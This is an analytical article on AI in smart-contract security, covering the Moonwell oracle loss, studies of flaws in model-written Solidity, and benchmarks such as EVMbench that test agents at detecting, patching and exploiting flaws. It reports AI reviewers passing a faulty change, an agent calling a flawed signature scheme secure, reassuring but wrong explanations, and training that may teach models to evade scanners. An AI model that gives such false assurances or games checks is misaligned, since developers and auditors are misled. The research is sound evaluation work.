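The proposal took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC, and bots began liquidating loans in the same block, or batch of transactions. Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limits on new cbETH deposits and loans almost to zero. By then the bots had seized 1,096 cbETH, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*. The new limits did not protect existing borrowers. Correcting the feed required a vote and a timelock that together took five days. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted by Protos, nobody could bypass them.

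Moonwell's bad debt came to $1,779,044. Rekt's breakdown by asset suggests that the 1,096 cbETH the bots seized explains only part of it, although most accounts connect the two directly. About $1.03 million of the debt, or 58 percent, was owed in cbETH, and people who had put up cbETH as collateral would have had little reason to borrow more of it. Most of that 58 percent probably came from a second group of users Rekt describes, who deposited a little collateral, borrowed cbETH at the false price and kept it.

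The borrowers' own losses were larger. Moonwell's recovery plan puts them at about $2.68 million across 181 people, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). The plan values the seized cbETH at $2,200 each and subtracts the debt that liquidators repaid. Even before subtracting debt, 1,096 cbETH is worth only $2.41 million at that price, so liquidators probably seized at least 120 more before the liquidations ended on February 18. The $2.68 million overlaps with the $1.78 million, so adding them would exaggerate the damage. For example, the plan's method gives the borrower in the table a loss of $21,989, but if that borrower keeps the $10,000 loan and never repays it, $9,989 of the loss falls on Moonwell instead.

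### The checks that the change passed

The error entered through pull request 578, a set of proposed edits that other people could inspect before the project accepted it. A core Moonwell contributor submitted the request, which changed four files. GitHub's AI tool, Copilot, reviewed all four and left four comments. Nobody pointed out the wrong feed before human reviewers approved the edits and holders of Moonwell's token then approved the proposal with 99.1 percent in favor.

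These checks were weaker than one would expect from their number. Token holders voting on MIP-X43 were deciding whether Moonwell should adopt the new Chainlink contracts, and few are likely to have compared each asset with the name of its feed, so the vote added almost nothing to the technical review. The detailed accounts describe no outside audit of the change. Halborn, a security firm, had one engineer spend three days assessing other Moonwell contracts from the same repository, but that was in February 2025, a year before this change.

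Moonwell had tests, and one of the edits improved a test so that it would fail if a feed returned a price of zero or less. A price of $1.12 passes that test, but it would have failed any test that compared it with the old price or the price on a large exchange, even if the test had allowed cbETH to lose half its value overnight. Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading firm Trading Strategy said at the time that automated tests catch such errors whether a person or a model wrote the code, but that Moonwell had no test for a sensible price. BlockSec similarly recommends confirming before deployment that each asset uses its intended price source.

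A limit inside the live contract that rejected any price far from the last accepted one would have been better still, and would probably have stopped the losses of both November and February. The November error came from an outside company and the February error from Moonwell's own setting, but both times Moonwell's contracts accepted an impossible price. Rekt describes the two errors as the same missing multiplication, which does not fit the other accounts of November.

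Moonwell could also have switched one market at a time. An earlier proposal had moved only three feeds to the new system, but MIP-X43 moved all the rest at once. If cbETH had gone first, with a low limit on deposits and loans, the same mistake might have cost a few thousand dollars.

### The dispute over blame

The edit history of pull request 578 contains the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", naming what was then Anthropic's newest model. Krum Pashov, a well-known smart contract auditor, drew attention to the line on February 17. His first post said that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code" and asked whether this was the first hack of vibe-coded Solidity, according to Bitcoin Index's *The First AI-Coded DeFi Exploit*. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he soon softened his position,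 saying that a senior developer could have made the same mistake and that the real failure was in the checking.

The public evidence fits the second view better. Rekt reports that, in the edits that carry the model's name, the model corrected the handling of certain numbers, avoided deploying the same contract twice, removed an unused line and improved the test for negative prices. This list does not include choosing the feed for cbETH, so it does not support Rekt's conclusion that the AI made the error. DailyCoin's *$1.8M Gone in Minutes* is more careful and finds no conclusive public evidence that AI caused the bug.

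The list doesn't rule out the model's responsibility either. A co-author line applies to a whole batch of edits, so it can't show who chose a particular setting. A developer can also paste in or retype a model's work without adding such a line. Only the contributor's record of working with the model could settle the question.

After the loss, Ohtamaa gave Claude the pull request and asked it to find which oracle address was incorrect and why. Even a perfect answer would reveal little about ordinary review, because he had told the model that there was an error and what kind to look for, information that Moonwell's reviewers didn't have.

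A subtler argument against the model is that AI makes bad code look good. Patrick Collins of the audit firm Cyfrin argued that AI is very good at persuading developers that their code is sound, and Rekt added that tidy formatting and careful handling of rare cases can lower a reviewer's guard. This is plausible, and the improved test for negative prices might reassure a reviewer. But people write reassuring code too. Balancer's developers labeled their rounding error as minimal, and the flaw survived for years. Showing that AI makes the problem worse would require comparing how carefully reviewers read AI-written and human-written code.

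The amount of code may matter more than how it looks. Protos reports that observers found more than 1,000 commits (saved batches of edits) from the previous week on the contributor's public profile, or about one every ten minutes, day and night. Some may have been tiny or automatic, and nobody has shown that the contributor hurried this change. Still, no colleague could read code closely at that rate. If models let one developer produce the work of ten, a project with the same number of reviewers gets much less review per line, even if the model makes no more mistakes than a person.

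### Other losses from AI-written code

Documented losses from AI-written contracts are rare. Commentators cite Moonwell as the first, but even there it remains unproven that the model was responsible for the error. Other cases may have gone unrecognized. The AI's involvement at Moonwell was visible only because the code is public and the contributor left in the line naming the model as co-author. Otherwise, the episode would have looked like another mispriced asset at a protocol that had already had two.

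News coverage can also make the evidence look firmer than it is. *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the model as co-author of the faulty code. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. Counting such entries would partly measure how often journalists had repeated Pashov's first post.

Moonwell shows that a change a model helped write can pass an AI reviewer, human reviewers, a set of tests and a public vote, and then cost users millions of dollars, even when the error is obvious from the resulting price. The case is better evidence about AI as a reviewer than as an author. Whoever chose the feed, Copilot reviewed every file in the change and did not report the problem, and Claude edited nearby code without preventing it.

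Case reports like these cannot show how often AI causes losses, however many are collected. A failure rate also depends on the changes that never failed, which case reports leave out, as they do for thefts from audited contracts. Even the failure rates would not compare AI and human authors fairly if developers gave models the easier work. A fairer test is to ask models for contracts with a known purpose and examine everything they produce, including the contracts that nobody would have robbed.

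## Experiments on the contracts that models write

Researchers have had models write thousands of contracts and functions and then examined the code. Models clearly introduce flaws, including reentrancy, which programmers have known how to prevent since 2016. It is much harder to tell from these experiments how often the flaws are dangerous, or whether human developers would have introduced fewer.

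In February 2026, Do and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave 34 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated the set ten times, and collected 1,033 contracts. They then checked every contract with Slither, a free static-analysis tool that looks for more than 100 known kinds of weakness. Each alert, or flag, may or may not mark a real flaw. The researchers counted a contract as vulnerable if it had at least one flag of low, medium or high severity.

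By that standard, 47.4 percent of GPT-4.1's contracts were vulnerable, compared with 53.2 percent of Gemini's and more than 75 percent of Sonnet's.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 354 | 364 | 315 |
| Lines of code | 11,729 | 21,343 | 69,987 |
| Reentrancy flags | 48 | 71 | 138 |
| Access-control flags | 10 | 16 | 70 |
| All low-severity flags | 174 | 236 | 458 |
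| All medium-severity flags | 34 | 17 | 90 |
| All high-severity flags | 24 | 41 | 16 |

Four fifths of the 1,090 flags are low severity. Sonnet's contracts had only 16 high-severity flags of any kind, so Slither must have rated at least 122 of their 138 reentrancy flags medium or low. Slither's mildest reentrancy alerts cover cases where a repeated call could put log entries in the wrong order but not take money.

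Sonnet's count of access-control flags is harder to dismiss. Do and colleagues write that the three models had about the same number, but their table shows seven times as many for Sonnet as for GPT-4.1.

### Flags per contract and per line

Given the same prompts, Sonnet wrote contracts averaging 222 lines, Gemini 59 and GPT-4.1 33. A longer program has more places to go wrong, so comparing the models by flagged contracts partly compares the length of their code. Several other measures can be calculated from the paper's totals.

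| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with any flag | 47.4% | 53.2% | over 75% |
| Medium or high flags per 100 contracts | 16 | 16 | 34 |
| High flags per 100 contracts | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| All flags per 1,000 lines | 19.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| High flags per 1,000 lines | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Access-control flags per 1,000 lines | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The ranking reverses when high-severity flags are counted per line, and Sonnet does best by a factor of eight or nine. Access control is the exception, as Sonnet is still slightly worse than the others per line.

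Someone deploying a contract puts the whole program on the blockchain, so the figures per contract matter more to them. The share of contracts with any flag measures how often the tool will give them something to look into, but it is a poor guide to the risk of theft because most flags are minor. The number of high-severity flags per contract is a better guide, and Sonnet has a small lead on that measure. Adding the medium-severity flags puts Sonnet last again.

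The number of flags per line can badly mislead someone deploying a contract. Suppose a 50-line contract contains one dangerous flaw, a rate of 20 per 1,000 lines. If the model pads the contract with 450 harmless lines, the rate falls to 2, but an attacker can still take just as much money. Do and colleagues estimate that every extra 100 lines raises the number of flags by about 15 percent, so flags increase far less than proportionally with length. Dividing by length therefore makes the models that write the longest contracts look better. The rate per line is more useful to a team that needs several thousand lines no matter who writes them, and wants to know how many problems its reviewers should expect.

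The differences in high-severity flags may also be less reliable than one would expect from 1,033 contracts, because ten answers to one prompt are not independent tests. If one prompt led Gemini to make the same serious mistake in every round, that prompt alone would account for 10 of its 41 high-severity flags.

### What the prompts asked for

Do and colleagues based their prompts on 52 contract samples, chosen because they were vulnerable, from public collections of flawed code. Of these, 15 had access-control problems and 9 had reentrancy. GPT-4.1 described each sample's purpose without saying how to build it, and a second model reworded the descriptions in the language of a junior developer.

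A prompt can reproduce a contract's flaw even when it leaves out the implementation. One of the samples pays refunds to a list of addresses and cancels all the payments if any one of them fails, so a single recipient that rejects its payment can block everyone's refund. The prompt derived from this contract specifies exactly that behavior, so a model could avoid the flaw only by departing from the prompt.

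The models also had only one attempt at each contract and could not run tests or correct mistakes, and the prompts did not ask for secure code. These choices suit the experiment's purpose, which was to imitate an inexperienced programmer who checks only that the code is valid Solidity, but they make the results a poor estimate of what a professional team would get from the same models.

Nobody checked the flags by hand, so some are probably false alarms. Slither will also have missed some flaws. Do and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect complex flaws that depend on markets, so a contract with a price oracle flaw might pass the scan with no flags.

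The most serious weakness is the lack of a human control group. The original 52 contracts can't serve as one, because the researchers picked them for their flaws. The figures of 47 and 75 percent don't show that models are worse than programmers, because Slither might also flag half of the contracts that junior developers would write from the same prompts.

The paper is also inconsistent about which models it tested. It refers to GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, and to both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, though apparently only one model from each family was tested.

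### Code that works and code that is safe

*SolEval* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition of a flaw, counting only the flags that Slither rates as both high risk and high confidence. It tests models on 1,125 functions from nine public code repositories. For each function, a model received the heading, a description and the relevant surrounding code, and the researchers replaced the original function with the model's answer.

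Even under the stricter definition, flaw rates ranged from 10.6 to 34.0 percent. The lowest rate belonged to a small DeepSeek model. Fewer than 7 percent of its first attempts compiled, and only 2.1 percent passed their tests. Slither can only inspect code that compiles, so the low flaw rate probably reflects the few easy functions that the model managed to finish. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote working functions most often, had a flaw rate of 26.6 percent.

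A flaw rate therefore means little without the share of code that works, since an empty function has no vulnerabilities. In *SolContractEval*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured that share for whole contracts. They took 124 contracts from Ethereum, each from a project with more than 1,000 past transactions, and gave six models the outline of each contract with the function bodies removed. To test each completed contract, they replayed the first 1,000 real transactions on a private network. The new contract passed only if it returned the same results, recorded the same events and stored the same values as the original.

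Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. On the first attempt, 85.5 percent of its contracts compiled but only 40.7 percent passed. When it wrote one function at a time and the researchers left the rest of the contract intact, every function passed separately in 65.9 percent of contracts. The gap between 65.9 and 40.7 percent suggests that many failures come from functions that do not fit together, and a reviewer reading one function at a time is likely to miss these failures.

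One of the failures clearly affects security. The original contract had a function that let its owner end a token sale and create 66 tokens for themselves, and a check stopped the function from running twice. A model left out that check, so the owner could have kept creating tokens.

Replaying old transactions is still a weak test of security, because most of them come from people using the contract as intended. The test also rewards a model for reproducing a human programmer's mistakes. If the original contract lacks a check and the model adds it, the new contract may fail the test because it refuses a transaction that the old one accepted.

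Models may have achieved some of these successes more by recalling code from their training data than by skill. In 12.5 percent of its tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash was stopped by a filter that blocks output too similar to existing material. Token contracts are much alike, so the filter may have reacted to standard code. But training contamination could also explain the stoppages, and models could do worse on a contract unlike any already public. Ye and colleagues had rewritten the descriptions to reduce the risk of contamination.

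In *Beyond Code Similarity*, Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues (2025) gave four models the descriptions of 500 human-written functions from deployed contracts and compared the models' functions with the originals. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were already old when the study appeared in November 2025. Only 198 of the originals compiled outside their projects, so the tests of behavior cover at most those. When the models had only a description, their functions gave the same result as the originals in 21 to 26 percent of test calls. Only 7 to 9 percent of functions matched on every call, and Gemini's figure is based on 11 functions.

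The models' functions were simpler than the originals and cost less to run. Salzano and colleagues say in their abstract that this is often because the models omitted validation, the checks that reject bad inputs. In one of their examples, the human programmer's function rejects two kinds of input and GPT-4o's rejects only one.

Their later analysis makes this explanation doubtful. They counted the commands that Solidity programmers normally use for such checks, and in six of eight combinations of model and prompt they found no significant difference between the models' functions and the originals. The other two differences were small. In one case GPT-4o added a check that the original lacked, and the test counted this as a mismatch. The count does not show whether the models chose the right checks, and nobody scanned the functions for vulnerabilities. So the study is good evidence that these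 models often misunderstood what a function should do, but only weak evidence that they tend to omit safeguards.

### Prompting and retrieval

Asking a model for secure code may not be enough to get it. In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (June 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues asked three open models for a "high-quality, secure, and complete" contract. They inspected five of the results and still found the ordering mistake that allows reentrancy.

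Chen and colleagues used 5,470 contracts, 547 of them for testing, and had the models write each contract from a short description with no outline to fill in. All three models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The main scores measure how closely each contract resembles the human-written one. They are a poor measure of safety, because moving one line can open a reentrancy hole and leave the text almost unchanged. Even after further training on Solidity, only 31.3 percent of the best model's contracts compiled, and the other two models stayed below 10 percent. Chen and colleagues point out that some of these failures came from missing outside libraries.

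The security comparison between methods covered just one task, a function that returns money to losing bidders in an auction. Slither flagged reentrancy when the model had only a plain prompt and when the prompt told it to reason in steps, even though the template for those steps included a check for reentrancy. Slither found no reentrancy when the prompt included examples of other contracts or when the model had received further training.

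One function per method is far too small a sample to rank the methods. The flaw flagged in the plain version was probably harmless, because that function sent money with a command that leaves the recipient too little computing budget to make a second withdrawal. The step-by-step version used a command without that limit, so its flaw was real.

Retrieval, which means showing a model similar existing code, has had larger tests. It helps models write code that works. In the experiment by Salzano and colleagues, five similar examples raised the share of matching calls from 21.7 to 45.2 percent for one DeepSeek model, but by barely more than one percentage point for CodeLlama, an open model from Meta.

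There is no sign of a similar gain in security. In SolEval (Peng et al.), 26.6 percent of the functions DeepSeek-V3 wrote had a serious flag when it was given a relevant example and the surrounding code, compared with 26.8 percent when it was given a random example and no surrounding code. The lowest rate, 23.7 percent, came from a random example with the surrounding code, so there is no consistent pattern. Retrieved code can also contain flaws, which the model may copy. A team that adds retrieval should expect fewer broken functions but plan for about as much security review as before.

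### Training a model to avoid flaws

Training has produced the largest reported improvement. In *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made SmartCoder-R1 by training an open model with 7 billion parameters in three stages.

The model first trained on about 186,000 Ethereum contracts, along with some general code and text. It then trained on 7,998 worked examples, in which written reasoning about security came before the code. Experts had checked these examples for flaws. In the last stage, the model wrote several answers to each task, and a program gave each answer 0.3 points for compiling, 0.5 for passing an automatic search for known flaws, and 0.2 for presenting its reasoning in the right format. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely.

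The experiment used 756 functions from 289 real contracts. Slither scanned the code that compiled, and experts reviewed 100 samples, starting with those that had the most severe warnings. Separate tests checked whether each function worked correctly.

| Model | Compiled code with a flaw | All code that compiled, worked and had no known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 34.7% |
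| SmartCoder-R1 without the worked examples | 27.1% | 32.7% |
| SmartCoder-R1 without the practice stage | 18.7% | 24.2% |
| SmartCoder-R1, all stages | 8.6% | 50.5% |

SmartCoder-R1 wrote working functions only slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (53.8 versus 52.9 percent). Nearly all of its advantage comes from its lower flaw rate, and removing either the worked examples or the practice stage eliminates much of that advantage. When Yu and colleagues put more emphasis on security, by raising the points for passing the flaw search from 0.5 to 0.7 and cutting those for compiling, the flaw rate rose to 15.3 percent.

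The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the training and the test overlap. The practice stage rewarded code that passed an automatic search for known patterns, and the test relied mainly on another automatic search. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the patterns that such tools detect without getting better at avoiding the mistakes they miss. The expert review partly addresses this problem, but the experts concentrated on code that Slither had flagged.

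A case study in the paper suggests that SmartCoder-R1's explanations can make its code sound safer than it is. SmartCoder-R1 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a function that lets an owner give up control of a contract. SmartCoder-R1's function records the event before changing the owner, and Yu and colleagues present this order as protection against reentrancy. But recording an event does not let any outside code run, so neither order is safer.

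Yu and colleagues also list the flaws that remained after training. Of 147 flaws, 48 were reentrancy (32.65 percent) and 18 were missing access control (12.24 percent). These percentages are shares of the remaining flaws, not of all the functions the model wrote. The list covers 83 functions, but a flaw rate of 8.6 percent implies only about 57, and the paper does not explain the difference. If 83 is right, the flaw rate is about 12.5 percent, still well below GPT-4.1's.

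Reentrancy remains the most common flaw, even though the training explicitly rewarded the model for preventing it. A team could catch many of the remaining cases with little effort by scanning the code again before an audit.

Errors of intention are harder to catch that way. Yu and colleagues describe a withdrawal function written by another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that was supposed to pay a developer's fee and send the rest of the money to a second recipient, but the code didn't subtract the fee. If the contract held 10 ether and owed a fee of 2, it would pay the 2 and then try to send 10 from the remaining 8. That payment would fail, and the network would undo the whole transaction, including the fee. So probably nobody could withdraw anything while a fee was due, although Yu and colleagues call the error a double payment. A single test withdrawal with a fee due would expose it.

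### Human developers, self-checking agents and newer models

None of the flaw rates above comes with a matching rate for human programmers. *SmartEval* (2026) goes furthest toward making a comparison possible. Its public collection pairs 9,000 model-written contracts with expert-written versions and includes a security report for each model-written contract. Researchers could start by scanning both sets with the same tool, but experts would still have to check what it flags, preferably without knowing which contracts a model wrote. Expert-written code is also a demanding standard. Many people who now ask a model for a contract could not have hired an expert, and their realistic alternative is to write one themselves or copy an existing one.

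Most of these experiments also stop at the model's first answer, while agents can compile their code, test it and try again. In SmartEval, one agent writes the contract, another audits it and a third corrects it. Removing the security check that controls this process made the results more than twice as variable and reduced the share of contracts that compiled by 5.2 percentage points. These figures suggest that the check makes the output more reliable, but they do not show how many flaws it catches or misses.

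The results of Ye and colleagues give a rough idea of how much repeated attempts help. GPT-4o produced a contract that compiled on 68.5 percent of tasks with one attempt and on 94.4 percent with five. The share of tasks with a contract that behaved correctly rose less, from 33.4 to 45.2 percent. An agent can run the compiler to find out which attempts compile, but it has no equally simple way to find out which behave correctly, because a new contract has no past transactions to replay. The agent has to write its own tests, and if it misunderstood the task, its tests may repeat the misunderstanding.

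Do and colleagues argue that a model's review of its own code cannot replace an independent audit, because the model can miss flaws and wrongly declare the code safe. This is plausible, and an AI reviewer at Moonwell did pass a faulty change that a model had helped to write. But Do and colleagues did not test self-review, so their experiment does not measure how much it would help.

The newest model in these flaw counts is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, which is older than the model named in Moonwell's edit history. The figures for working code are almost certainly out of date, because models have improved quickly since those tests. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the much older GPT-3.5 passed 12.1 percent of tasks on the first attempt, less than a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

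It is less certain that flaw rates have also fallen. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each compiled about 84 percent of functions, and more than 30 percent of that code was flawed. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, compiled only 51 percent but had a flaw rate of 10.9 percent. Stronger models probably complete harder functions, which leave more room for mistakes. Late-2026 models may no longer have this problem, but it cannot be confirmed from the published counts.

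A new count would not be expensive. The whole experiment by Do and colleagues cost $39, the price of one month's subscription to a coding tool. Most of the money for a better study would go to programmers to write contracts from the same prompts and auditors to check which flags are real.

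## Benchmarks of how well models and tools find flaws

Researchers measure a reviewer's detection rate with a benchmark, a fixed set of code whose flaws they already know. On EVMbench, the best-known benchmark for smart contracts, the top AI agent in February 2026 found 45.6 percent of the flaws. An agent built on a model released that April found 65.8 percent, or 80.8 percent when it could consult auditing instructions that others had published. The scoring does not deduct points for false alarms, and the models may have learned about many of the flaws during training.

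### Static analysis before AI agents

Before AI agents, automatic review meant tools like Slither. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) ran five such tools on the contracts involved in 127 real attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion, to find out how many the tools would have prevented. The tools flagged the exploited flaw in 11 attacks (about 9 percent), which accounted for $149.8 million, or 6 percent of the losses.

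All 11 attacks that the tools detected were reentrancy attacks. Slither detected all 11, and the other four tools together detected just one. Slither therefore did very well on a flaw it was built to find, catching 11 of the 13 reentrancy attacks in the collection. The overall result was poor because the tools had no rule for most of the other attacks. Missing logic or a missing sanity check played a part in 42 attacks and a manipulated price oracle in 29, and none of the five tools checks for either.

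Slither also raised 69 reentrancy alerts unrelated to the thefts. Chaliasos and colleagues did not check these by hand, but they argue that most must be false or harmless, because the contracts held millions of dollars and thieves would have used any real flaw. That is probably right for most of the alerts, but the flaw at Truebit went unused for about five years. In the researchers' survey of 49 developers and auditors, developers cared more about missed flaws, while auditors cared more about false alarms because they have to sort through the reports. Three quarters of the auditors spent no more than a fifth of their time on such tools.

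These results are for tools from 2023. Gulamov's *CTFBench* cites a later comparison in which eight static analyzers missed about half of the flaws, and at most 10 percent of their warnings were correct. The higher detection rate doesn't mean that the tools had improved fivefold, because a test set of flaws the tools have rules for gives a better score than a list of real thefts.

More recent work combines static analysis with AI models. Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, tested 15 inexpensive models on 176 short code examples arranged in nearly identical pairs, one with a flaw and one without. A reviewer does well only by flagging the flawed version and passing the clean one. In the original files, the names of contracts and functions often gave the flaw away. When the researchers changed the names, the models'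 balanced accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: flawed contracts that the model flagged and clean contracts that it passed.)

Giving the models Slither's report as well raised their accuracy by 3 to 4 points. But the models then tended to repeat Slither's findings, even when prompted to try to disprove them. For one Alibaba model, the number of findings that matched Slither's more than quadrupled. A team that shows a model the tool's report therefore can't treat the model's agreement as a second opinion. Susan and colleagues excluded the most expensive models to save money, and stronger models may be less easily led.

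### How EVMbench works

OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench on February 18, 2026. It contains 120 serious flaws from 40 audits. Most of the flaws come from open contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code, and the rest come from audits of Paradigm's Tempo project, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*. EVMbench uses whole codebases rather than the short examples in older collections, so an agent has to work out which of many files matter.

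The table covers the three kinds of task, combining Help Net Security's description with the flaw counts and top scores from Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

| Task | Flaws | What the agent does | What counts as success | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | Reads the code and writes an audit report | The report describes the known flaw | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
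| Patch | 45 | Edits the code | The attack fails and the project's own tests still pass | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | 24 | Attacks the contract on a private blockchain | The attack changes balances as intended | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

Agents have no internet access during the test, so they cannot look up the original audit. A program can check whether a patch or an attack worked, but grading an agent's audit report requires reading it, so EVMbench uses another AI model, GPT-5, to compare each report with the list of known flaws.

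Peng and colleagues tested this judge on altered reports. It accepted all 120 findings that were correct but slightly reworded. It wrongly accepted 3 of 120 incorrect findings, and 4 of 120 when the report opened with a false statement that its findings matched the answers. Two newer models each made one mistake per 120 findings in both tests. The judge's errors are therefore too rare to change the scores much.

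### The re-evaluation of March 2026

Most of the original tests paired each model with its maker's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its steps. A good score could therefore be due to the model or to the scaffold. Peng and colleagues reran the detection task with 26 configurations, using three scaffolds and models from four families.

Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, finding 57 of 120 flaws (47.5 percent). Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools found 45, most of the GPT configurations found between 26 and 35, and Gemini 3 Pro came last with 20. The two Gemini models were released three months apart, and the 25-flaw difference between them is larger than the gap between second and last place among the other configurations. A ranking of companies based on whichever model was available would have been out of date within weeks.

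The table shows how many flaws the same model found with its maker's scaffold and with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 27 | 33 |
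| GPT-5.3-Codex, highest effort | 30 | 28 |

OpenCode did better in five of six comparisons, by up to 6 flaws, or 5 percentage points. Peng and colleagues conclude that the scaffold affects the results enough to change rankings. That is plausible, but they ran most configurations only once, and if each scaffold were equally likely to win each comparison, OpenCode would still win at least five of six about 11 percent of the time. The effect of effort is equally uncertain. GPT-5.3-Codex found fewer flaws at high effort than at low, which could easily be luck.

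Peng and colleagues also collected 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, each with one flaw to find. The newest model they tested came out on February 19, so no model's training data could have included these thefts. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases graded for it (65 percent), and GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort found it in 13 of 22 (59 percent). The two would have tied if Opus had missed the flaws in its two ungraded cases. No agent carried out a profitable attack in any of the 22 cases.

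With so few cases, a score of 65 percent is compatible with a true detection rate of about 43 to 82 percent. The rankings also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools ranked second on the 120 older flaws but last on the thefts, where it found 6 of 20. A team choosing a model should test several on its own code and put little weight on small differences in a published ranking.

### Flaws that agents catch and flaws they miss

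All 26 configurations found the flaw in one project, Canto, and their average score on two others was 88 percent. Peng and colleagues describe these easy cases as missing access controls and simple reentrancy. Among the 22 thefts, at least seven of the eight agents tested caught each of six flaws. Each of these flaws lay within a single function, and one was an unchecked multiplication that could overflow.

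No configuration found either of the two flaws in Sequence, a digital wallet run by smart contract. One let an attacker bypass a check by chaining signatures, and the other let somebody reuse part of a signature meant for a group of calls. To find them, a reviewer has to follow how the signature checks behave when one call runs inside another. Opus 4.6 examined the chained signatures and reported them as secure. This is worse than not mentioning them, because a developer might then tell human auditors to look elsewhere.

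Only Opus 4.6 found a flaw in Coinbase's wallet, which exists on several blockchains and keeps a numbered list of owners on each. An owner could sign an instruction to remove owner number 2, and the same signed instruction was valid on every chain. If number 2 was a lost phone on one chain and the user's main key on another, somebody could copy the instruction from the first chain to the second and remove the main key. Every line of the removal function does what it should, so a reviewer can see the flaw only by considering two chains together.

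The lending project Abracadabra had four serious flaws, and only 4 of the 26 configurations found any of them. All 26 missed one caused by rounding in the wrong direction, the same kind of error that thieves later exploited at Balancer. No agent found the flaw behind four of the 22 thefts, and only one agent found the flaw behind five others. Those cases mostly involved several contracts working together, or a contract that relied on an outside service without the necessary checks.

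The class of a flaw is only a rough guide to how hard it is to find. One of the thefts exploited a contract that traded on an exchange. The exchange was supposed to call the contract back to collect its payment, but the contract never checked that the caller was the exchange, so anyone could call it and take tokens. Agents usually catch missing access checks, but only one in eight noticed this one. A reviewer had to know how the exchange worked to find it, whereas a missing check on a function that creates new money is obvious from the function alone.

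Static analysis and AI agents are also both good at finding reentrancy. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 541 past thefts, and the agents identified reentrancy more reliably than any other class of flaw. Slither already finds most reentrancy at almost no cost, so an agent's total score overstates how much it adds for a team that runs Slither first.

Zhou, who wrote the re-evaluation with Peng and Wu, concluded that agents catch well-known patterns but cannot replace human judgment, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*. Zhou works for BlockSec, a security company with an interest in that conclusion, but the March results supported it. The models have improved a great deal since then.

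### Newer models

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran EVMbench with models released by the end of May 2026. It tested each agent alone and then with access to 83 "skills". A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can open when it seems useful, such as a checklist for reviewing a lending contract. The last column gives the share of the prize money attached to the flaws that each agent found without skills.

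| Model | Flaws found alone | Flaws found with skills available | Share of prize money, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79 (65.8%) | 97 (80.8%) | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 (51.7%) | 64 (53.3%) | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 (39.2%) | 50 (41.7%) | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 (30.0%) | 41 (34.2%) | 3.3% |

In about three months, the best score for a general-purpose agent rose from 57 flaws to 79, or to 97 with skills. Companies have released stronger models since May, so even 97 is unlikely to be the limit at the end of 2026. There is still reason for caution, because the half of the flaws that Opus 4.8 found carried only a quarter of the prize money, so it tended to miss the ones with the largest awards.

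Specialized tools have less of an advantage over general models than they did. The security company Nethermind sells AuditAgent, which checks its own findings before reporting them. *AuditAgent on EVMBench*, published by Nethermind, reports a score of 67 percent for the tool, against 47 percent for Opus 4.6 and 38 percent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 has since come within about a point of AuditAgent's score without specialized tooling. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored at most 28 percent on the same flaws, so the details of a test can change a score by 10 points.

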